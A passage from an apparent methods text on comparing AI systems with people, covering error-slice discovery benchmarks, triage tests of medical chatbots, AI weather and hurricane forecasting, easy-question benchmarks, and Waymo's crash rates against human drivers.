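Eyuboglu and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose weaknesses they already knew. They took datasets with detailed labels and changed the training data so that a model would probably do badly on one labelled group. If the trained model's accuracy on that group was at least 10 points lower than on the other cases, they hid the group's label and tested whether Domino could find the group. They ran this test on 1,235 models: 984 for photographs, 221 for chest X-rays and 30 for recordings of brain activity.

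They planted three types of weakness, based on the known causes of hidden stratification. To make a *rare* slice, they cut a subgroup to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a *correlation* slice, they made an irrelevant feature correlate with the right answer, as chest drains do with pneumothorax. For a *noisy-label* slice, they mislabelled between 1% and 30% of a subgroup.

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. Most comparisons of this kind use a score called *precision-at-10*, which is the number of cases from the planted slice among the ten that a method places most confidently in a group. A method returns several groups, and only the best match counts toward the score. An evaluator with a real model can't pick the best match without already knowing the weakness.

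Domino's success depended on the type of slice. On photographs, its average precision-at-10 for rare and noisy-label slices was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices, it did worse than a baseline that sorted the cases by their correct label and the model's answer. With the pneumothorax model, this baseline would group all the missed cases together, but someone would still have to notice that most of them had no drain, as the radiologist did.

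Eyuboglu and colleagues found that rare slices were generally the hardest. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, got a different order when they tested four methods on dcbench, the public version of this benchmark. MCSD is their own method, which looks for cases with high losses that are close together in a network's representation. PlaneSpot is an earlier clustering method. The table gives precision-at-10:

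| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Here the two best methods did worst on correlation slices, so which type is hardest seems to depend on the details of the test.

The 36% figure may understate how well Domino works. A trained model can have other weaknesses that nobody labelled, and a method that finds one of those instead of the planted slice gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models that were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% or 80% outside it, with the remaining errors scattered at random. The methods usually scored higher on these simulated models.

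However, a gap of 35 or 40 points is far larger than the 5-point margins used in the screening studies, and the researchers found weakly planted slices especially hard to discover. Planted slices may also be easier to find than natural ones because each corresponds to a label that somebody had already thought to record. Yu and colleagues object that such benchmarks can miss failures that the labels don't capture.

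The experiments also support searching a second network's representation rather than the trained model's own. On photographs, precision-at-10 was nearly 15 points lower with the model's own representation than with CLIP's. The difference was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on an irrelevant feature has to represent it.

### Newer benchmarks

Scores have risen since Domino, but they are hard to compare across papers. Konforti and colleagues report a precision-at-10 of 0.78 to 1.00 for CB-SLICE on four datasets. On the same models, Domino scored 0.41 to 0.86 and Spotlight 0.20 or less. One of the datasets is Waterbirds, in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The weak groups are the birds on the wrong background. Domino scored 0.62 and 0.72 on the two Waterbirds models that CB-SLICE could also analyse, but Zhang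 and colleagues report 1.00 for Domino on the same dataset. The scores probably differ partly because Konforti and colleagues searched a sample in which mismatched birds were rare, as they are in the training data.

Precision-at-10 can also make a group look purer than it is. On one Waterbirds model, 72% of Domino's top ten cases belonged to the weak groups, but only 17% of all the cases in its matching groups did. For CB-SLICE, the figures were 78% and 70%. CB-SLICE has an advantage on this measure because it clusters only wrong answers, and weak groups make up a larger share of the errors than of the whole dataset.

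Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from real errors instead of planted ones. They ran five object-locating models on about 12,000 images, and three computer-vision researchers reviewed the errors and defined 42 weak slices, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. On the object-detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, and HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, had 0.63. Of the 102 slices GH-ESD proposed, 74% were related to one the researchers had defined, compared with 36% of the 3,666 that HiBug2 proposed.

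This benchmark is closer to real use, but it is still easier than real use. Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the experts' slices with the correct answer, which removes the scattered mistakes that normally make a search difficult. GH-ESD used a language model to propose slices, and the same model judged whether the proposed slices matched the experts'.

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEIM, a benchmark of nine language datasets for tasks such as judging grammar and detecting toxic comments. In one test, a method learns a model's weak groups from labelled examples, then flags new cases that the model will probably get wrong. Averaged over the datasets, 51% to 63% of the cases flagged by Edisa, the researchers' own method, were errors, depending on the model, compared with 38% to 51% for Domino. Simply flagging the cases on which the model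 was least confident did about as well as Domino or better, at 47% to 51%.

DEIM also has a test that plants wrong answers sharing a feature, such as a negation, among random cases. Edisa put 59% of the planted cases into weak groups and Domino put 54%. For both methods, only about 19% of the cases in those groups were planted. That figure is hard to interpret because the test's description implies that about half of all the cases were planted, so picking at random should have done better.

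In all these comparisons, the researchers who ran the test had also developed the winning method. An evaluator choosing between methods should probably give more weight to tests run by people who developed none of the methods being compared.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Finding a group of images is useful only if someone can work out what is wrong with them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and its errors were natural. They chose five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and made 60 groups of images: 20 from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot, and 20 drawn at random from the images in which the model had missed the object.

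Each student saw 12 groups without knowing where they came from. For each one, the student looked at 20 images, with the model's misses outlined in red, and wrote a description of where the model does badly. The student also marked the images that fitted the description. To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 images that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted it as correct if the model did at least 20 points worse there than on the object in general. For 136 of the 180 descriptions, they found enough matching images to decide:

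| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Descriptions fitted significantly more images for both algorithms than for the random errors, but only Domino had a significantly higher share of correct descriptions. The result for Domino is more convincing because one of the researchers had developed PlaneSpot, the other algorithm. It is compatible with Domino's 36% on the planted slices, which is the share of known weaknesses the method found. The 73% is the share of people's conclusions that were correct, and doesn't account for weaknesses they never saw.

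Even 73% may be too high. The researchers seem to have taken the matching images from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so some could have been the errors that prompted the description.

A description that fitted most of the images was no more likely to be correct. Of all the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. This is a problem for methods such as MCSD, which aim for more coherent groups, because a coherent group is easier to describe but the description is no more likely to be correct.

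Suppose that a model misses 20% of all trains, and also 20% of trains photographed in fog (40 out of 200), so it does no worse in fog than elsewhere. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors could still return 16 of the foggy trains that the model missed and only four that it detected. Anyone looking at these 20 images would see fog in every one and an error rate of 80%, and would naturally blame the fog, when in fact the algorithm had selected mostly failures from a group on which the model performs as well as usual.

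People also disagreed about what the groups showed. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. They gave three different descriptions for 30%. Some groups were easy to describe, such as one that all three called broccoli on pizza.

### Testing a search with decoys

A pattern can also be false because of chance, and *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, JANUS calculates the gap between the model's error rates on questions with and without that property. It then makes *decoys* by shuffling the yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy applies to as many questions as the original property but has no meaning,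 so any gap for a decoy is due to chance.

JANUS uses the decoys to set the smallest gap worth following up. At any proposed threshold,

estimated false share = (number of real properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of real properties that pass.

Suppose the threshold is a gap of at least 20 points, and 8 of 40 real properties and 5 of 100 decoys pass it. Since 5% of the decoys passed, about 2 of the 40 real properties would be expected to pass by chance. That is 25% of the 8 that passed, and JANUS allows only 10%, so it would need a stricter threshold. Properties that pass go on to a second set of questions, which the search hasn't used. JANUS confirms a property if its gap on those questions is in the same direction and at least 10 points.

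Repantis and colleagues tried this on three tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. They wrote the first test themselves. In each of its 160 questions, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. Half the questions needed a chain of three lookups, and the rest needed only one. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six out of ten properties, and five of those six involved long chains. It confirmed none on the other two tests, which were samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which has questions about long documents.

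The researchers also ran SliceLine on the same answers, and it returned groups with high error rates on all three:

| Test | Errors overall | A slice from SliceLine | Errors in the slice | Properties JANUS confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 36% | Long chain, needed rows not near the end, normal table layout | 95% | 6 of 10 |
| MuSiQue | 44% | Short question, first and last supporting paragraphs at least two places apart | 55% | 0 of 7 |
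| LongBench v2 | 51% | Shorter document, question overlaps heavily with it, few named entities | 93% | 0 of 41 |

The slice with a 95% error rate has better support than the LongBench slice, which has a 93% error rate. The first slice includes long chains, a difficulty that the researchers had built in and that showed up again in the second set of questions. No property in the LongBench slice has that support. JANUS tested properties one at a time, so it didn't rule out this exact combination, but the effect of one of the properties, named-entity density, largely failed to replicate in a separate analysis. In the 57 questions used for searching, the model's error rate was 36 points lower when the text was dense with named entities, while in the other 58 questions the difference was 5 points.

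That analysis also shows how easily a small test produces large gaps. Of 34 real properties, 20 had gaps of at least 10 points in the first set of questions. But 5% of the decoys had gaps of about 32 points or more, and only one real property, the density of named entities, exceeded that.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for testing many properties, doesn't use decoys, and it selected the same six properties on the first test and none on the others. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS falsely confirmed something in 3% to 9% of runs, compared with less than 2% for Benjamini–Hochberg. On LongBench, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's false reports by more than half.

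Programs that try many combinations need a stricter check because they have more chances to find a slice that stands out by luck. An evaluator can shuffle the errors, repeat the entire search, and compare the best real slice with the best one from each shuffled run. To compare a model with people, the evaluator shuffles d, the model's loss minus the human's, which keeps the two answers to each case together.

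The failure to confirm any weak slices on the public benchmarks is very little evidence that the model has none there. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, JANUS detected a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. A gap had to be about 37 points on the MuSiQue sample, and about 47 points on the LongBench sample, for JANUS to detect it in 80% of simulations. A model could therefore be much worse than people on some kind of question and still pass an audit of this size.

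### From a search result to a finding

These experiments suggest a procedure for turning a search result into evidence about a slice:

1. Search one sample of cases for groups where the model may be weak.
2. Write each group down as a definition that someone can apply to a new case without seeing the model's answer. If colleagues describe a group differently, treat each description as a separate candidate.
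3. Collect fresh cases that fit the definition, whether or not the model gets them right.
4. Give those cases to both the model and the people it would replace, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The third step deals with the foggy trains, because a fresh sample would include all the ones the model detects. It also removes the luck of choosing the most striking result from many.

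Suppose a search finds 25 wrist fractures in patients with a plaster cast. The model missed nine of them and radiologists missed four, a deficit of 20 points. The hospital then collects 200 new fractures in patients with casts. The model misses 40 and the radiologists miss 30, including 20 that both miss. The deficit is now 5 points, with an interval from about zero to 10 points. With a 5-point margin, the slice is undetermined, but the hospital has a much better idea of how many more cases it needs.

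When fresh cases are unavailable, an evaluator can split the original data, as Cherian and Candès suggest. *Chiseling* (2025) notes that splitting requires only very weak assumptions. *SubROC* (2025) automates this approach, using the part kept for testing to compare each slice with 1,000 random groups of the same size and balance of positive and negative cases. It then corrects for the number of slices tested.

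But a rare slice may then have very few cases left for the test. *Chiseling* proposes a method that uses data more efficiently, starting with the whole population and gradually cutting parts of it away. It chooses each cut by looking only at cases outside the remaining group, so the cases still inside can be used for an unbiased test.

Confirming slices separately also saves clinicians' time. An evaluator can search using only the model's errors, then ask radiologists to read just the fresh cases from the most suspicious slices. But a search that uses only the model's errors will miss slices where the model's error rate is ordinary and people do much better.

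A search also cannot find a weakness that hardly appears in the data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If a test set contains only daytime photographs, no algorithm will reveal that the model misses bicycles at night. An evaluator who suspects such a weakness has to collect or create examples that test for it.

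## Tests aimed at suspected weak spots

In a *targeted test*, the evaluator picks a kind of case where the model may be weak, or where a mistake would be serious, and collects or writes cases of that kind. If one street photograph in a thousand shows a bicycle at night, an evaluator would need about 200,000 random photographs to get 200 that do, so it is much easier to go out and photograph 200 bicycles at night. The evaluator can also write pairs of cases that differ in one detail, to see whether that detail changes the model's answer.

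If a model fails repeatedly on cases chosen to test a suspected weak spot, the weak spot exists. But the test's overall failure rate may differ from the rate in ordinary use, because the evaluator chose the mix of cases and it may not match the mix in deployment. A good result covers only the conditions the evaluator thought to test, so a detector that finds bicycles at night may still miss them in snow.

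### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested its *triage*, or advice on how urgently a patient should seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played the symptoms down or up, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 responses.

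Three doctors on the team independently set the correct urgency for each vignette from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and ChatGPT Health's advice was acceptable 96% of the time. It did much worse on the other half, which had one correct level each:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
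|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% in either direction | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% in either direction | |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The last row drew the most attention, but it covers only two conditions. ChatGPT Health rated an asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, too low in 5 of 32. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, none of its 128 responses rated the emergency too low. Adding those responses to the total would cut the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails real patients in an emergency, because the researchers chose the mix of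 conditions. The asthma result is more useful, since the failure recurred almost every time.

The paired vignettes exposed a fault that random sampling could easily have missed. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger.

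OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that health conversations don't usually go this way and that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The researchers did instruct the model to answer with one of four letters and not to ask clarifying questions.

### Retests on newer models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They gave the same vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. The models rated the four emergency vignettes too low at these rates:

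| Wording | Answer as a letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | 21% | 50% |

Two language models had to convert each written answer into a letter. With the patient's wording, every answer they scored as too low for an emergency contained advice to be seen the same day, often with an instruction to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The models scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". So the 50% exaggerates the danger, and a real patient could have replied with the reading.

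Requiring a letter answer doesn't always help the model, though. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers.

In every format, the models failed most often on the asthma vignette without test results. Either the models share a weakness there or the vignette's label is wrong. An independent doctor who reviewed some of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the case had to count as an emergency, although Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. The retest left out ChatGPT Health, so it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

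Tests in other areas of medicine found lower rates. On respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots rated 5.5% of emergencies too low, while 97% of all their errors were ratings that were too high. Their stated confidence was high for every missed emergency, so it didn't help identify them. They were least accurate on cases that needed an assessment within a week, at about 20%, whereas ChatGPT Health had done best in the middle of its scale. A weak spot in one branch of medicine may therefore not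 exist in another.

### Whether clinicians would do better at triage

Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't ask other doctors or nurses to triage the vignettes, so their test has no human baseline and can't show whether patients would get better advice from a nurse on a telephone line.

Weilnhammer and colleagues came closer by having 50 clinicians rate the psychiatric vignettes. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. On vignettes where at least 75% of the clinicians' ratings agreed that the case was an emergency, the chatbots gave too low a rating in 8.1% of trials. Up to a quarter of the clinicians' ratings on those vignettes could also have been too low, so the 8.1% is not evidence that the chatbots are worse than clinicians.

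OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares models with physicians on representative health conversations. The physicians wrote their answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians compared these with the models' answers. GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than the physicians who wrote answers. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and representative conversations probably include few emergencies. A hospital or health service would want a test that uses cases chosen for their danger and has both clinicians and the model answer them.

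### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is an obvious place to look for weakness in AI weather models. They learn from a few decades of past weather, which by definition contain nothing as extreme as a new record. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere, and these equations still apply when a record is broken. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that AI models now rival or outperform the leading physics-based systems on standard benchmarks. These benchmarks compare AI models with other software, not with human forecasters.

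*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes a disagreement about how well AI models predict extreme weather. In 2024, Olivetti and Messori found AI models slightly better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. In 2026, Zhang and other weather researchers (not the Apple team behind GH-ESD) concluded that AI models were worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind. These findings could both be right, because the training data include many events in the top 5% but none as extreme as a new record.

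But the concern about records came from studies that scored each forecast as a single number. Suppose the record somewhere is 40°C, and a model forecasts a 40% chance of 41°C and a 60% chance of 38°C. Its average forecast of 39.2°C looks like a missed record, even though a 40% chance of breaking the record is a useful warning. Testing only on days when a record was broken also distorts the comparison, because a model that predicted a record every day would look excellent.

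AI does better in later studies that scored probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI models missed far fewer heat records over land than the European weather centre's physics-based system, which runs many forecasts to estimate the odds. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Google's GraphCast beat the centre's main physics-based model for every type of record and every forecast length considered. That score measures how accurate the forecasts could be after statistical correction, so a model whose raw forecasts are too mild scores better than those forecasts deserve. The evidence that AI is generally weak at forecasting records now looks thin, at least for heat. A forecaster who reads only the single-number output could still be misled.

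### Hurricanes

Hurricanes are rare, and mistakes in forecasting them are harmful. AI forecasts of hurricanes can be compared with human ones because staff at the US National Hurricane Center write an official forecast for every storm. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks most accurately, and the official forecast came second (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026).

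The model kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September its track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength only kept pace with the official ones over the same period, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The most accurate strength forecasts came from a program that blends several models and corrects their biases.

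Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This widely quoted result compares the system with older software, not with people.

The official forecasters see the output of many models, including AI models, before they decide, so the comparison is with the existing service, not with people working without AI.

The National Weather Service still advises the public to follow the official forecast, which it says is more accurate than any single model over many storms. The 2025 track results contradict this for one season, but it may still hold over a longer period, or for track and strength taken together. Half a season contains a few dozen storms at most, and an average over them could hide a weakness on storms that strengthen unusually fast. For now, the results support relying on DeepMind's model for where a storm will go, but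 give less reason to prefer it for how strong the storm will be.

### Questions that people find easy

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for weak spots in general-purpose models, starting from embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media. They wrote new questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in families of four closely related ones.

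The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 86%. Some of that drop would occur even if mistakes were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The stricter score still matters to a company that wants to run a task unattended thousands of times.

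Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text. This makes vision the obvious place to test further. The 73% is a share of all errors rather than an error rate, so it also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures.

People also make mistakes on tests meant to be easy for them. SimpleBench, an earlier test of everyday reasoning, was designed so that people without specialist knowledge would beat the best models. Its nine human participants averaged 83.7%. The developers stated on the test's website that people were ahead of every model. That was still true when Claude Fable scored 81.9%, but they have since crossed the claim out.

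### Why tests built from failures exaggerate weakness

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This saves effort on questions every model can answer, but it makes models look weaker than they are on simple questions in general.

Suppose a model and a group of people each get 98% of 10,000 simple questions right, but make their mistakes on different questions. If a tester then asks both only the 200 questions the model got wrong, the model might score close to zero and people about 98%, even though they did equally well on the full set. Such a test is unfair to the model in the same way that a test made of optical illusions would be unfair to people.

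The filter in *Humanity's First Exam* was much less strict than this. It allowed 20 attempts at each question, so even if every model made random mistakes only 3% of the time, about 46% of questions would still pass. The filtering models were also older than the strongest ones available when the test came out. Both facts help explain how the top scores could be so high.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had a stricter filter. Its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that an AI could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% while chatbots were scoring above 90% on other popular tests, and much of that gap came from rejecting the questions AI could answer.

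As with a slice found by a search, the remedy is to use past failures only to choose the kind of question, then test with new questions of that kind. If models have miscounted mugs, the evaluator writes 200 new counting questions and keeps all of them.

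## Records from deployed systems: Waymo's crashes and school buses

An evaluator needs records from ordinary use to learn how often a system fails there. The most complete public records come from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had.

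### How to build a human benchmark

Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each, but these figures are hard to make comparable.

Waymo starts with police records of crashes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because the hub covers only Waymo's driving on ordinary streets. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Dense parts of a city usually have more crashes per mile, so a fleet that works downtown would look worse than it is when compared with the county average.

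Waymo has to report every crash in which someone claims an injury, while human drivers often don't call the police. Government researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the reported human rate of 2.56 injury crashes per million miles by 0.68, which raises it to 3.77. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause a serious injury or set off an airbag, which probably understates how much lower its rates are for those crashes.

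The human and Waymo crash rates must also use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo's rate is calculated the second way, so the human rate has to be based on the number of crashed vehicles. Using the number of crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate, since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

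Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller number of crashes. The published figures imply three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

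The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk and distracted ones. That is the right baseline for estimating the effect of replacing today's human driving with robotaxis, but it doesn't show whether Waymo beats a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's advantage is almost as large when the comparison is limited to newer cars. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

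### Results by crash type and city

Waymo also divides the crashes by type. In this table, "people" means the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, and a dash means that the hub gives no separate figure:

| Type of crash | Injury, people | Injury, Waymo | Airbag, people | Airbag, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
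| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | – | – |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| Sideways contact | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | – | – |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | – | – |
| Head-on | – | – | 13 | 9 |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, which accounts for nearly half of its total reduction. It had 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, but that figure depends heavily on the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the human total would be about 115 and Waymo's reduction about 23%.

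The differences are statistically significant except for two types of crash, head-on and secondary crashes with an airbag deployment. With nine head-on crashes against 13, Waymo's true rate could be from about 68% lower than people's to 31% higher, so this slice is undetermined unless the margin is very wide. In a secondary crash, a car gets caught up in a collision that began between others. For these crashes, the range runs from about 62% lower to roughly level with people. Waymo is therefore unlikely to be much worse than people in secondary crashes, although its lead isn't statistically established.

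*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. Finding no deficit is weak evidence that none exists, but Waymo did significantly better in most types, which is much stronger evidence.

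The results also vary by city:

| City | Waymo miles, millions | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the size of its lead in a city depends mostly on how often human drivers crash there.

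For crashes with a serious injury, the hub lists a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, meaning Waymo had none. This is stronger evidence in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, than in Atlanta, where they would have had only about two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no serious-injury crashes over Waymo's distance in Atlanta about 15% of the time.

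### The insurers' study

Waymo chose the methods behind these figures and has an interest in the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tried a different approach. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total.

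They read the reports on 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and excluded those off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash. For each of the other 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

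These judgements are subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted uncertain crashes against Waymo. They marked 39 of the 64 crashes "maybe", and leaving those out would raise the reduction to about 88%. The study relies on Waymo for the mileage. No other robotaxi company publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, so the result can't be extended to Waymo's competitors.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the paper and 4% higher according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. With one crash instead of two, the rate would have been 48% lower, and two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and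 the 84% reduction in injury crashes there makes it very unlikely that Waymo is worse than human drivers overall in that city.

The same thing happened with cyclists. Waymo's rate was 19% higher than people's in the IIHS study, based on three crashes. In the hub's larger dataset, which counts only crashes with injuries, Waymo had nine where people would have had 65.

The IIHS study helps explain Waymo's smaller lead in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often. A car can do less to avoid being hit from behind, though braking more gently may help.

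The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. Both are careful, but Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, about five times as high. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its taxis operate. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers by either method, 76% fewer in the IIHS data and 90% fewer in its own.

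Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have no passengers to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study. Empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's lead, because its crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% below the benchmark, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board.

### Crashes without mileage

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared crashes of automated vehicles, including cars with driver assistance, with similar crashes of human-driven ones. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they appeared to do worse at dawn or dusk, when their odds of a crash were about five times as high, and in turns, where the odds were about twice as high.

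The study had records of crashes but not of the miles driven in each condition, so these odds describe how the crashes were distributed. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes, 50 of them at dusk, and robotaxis have 100 over the same distance, 20 of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are nearly five times as high for the robotaxis, even though they had fewer crashes at dusk than people did. Dusk would be the robotaxis' weakest time relative to their own record, but they would still be safer than people at dusk if both did the same share of their driving then.

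In the IIHS data, about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues don't conclude from this that Waymo's risk is higher in the dark, because nobody publishes mileage by lighting. But per million miles driven in all lighting conditions, Waymo had about 0.5 crashes in the dark and people had about 1.1. Waymo would therefore be worse in the dark only if people did more than twice as large a share of their driving at night as Waymo does, which seems unlikely for a taxi service. The 2024 result is a good reason to collect mileage data for dawn, dusk and turns, but it doesn't establish that Waymo is worse than people in those situations.

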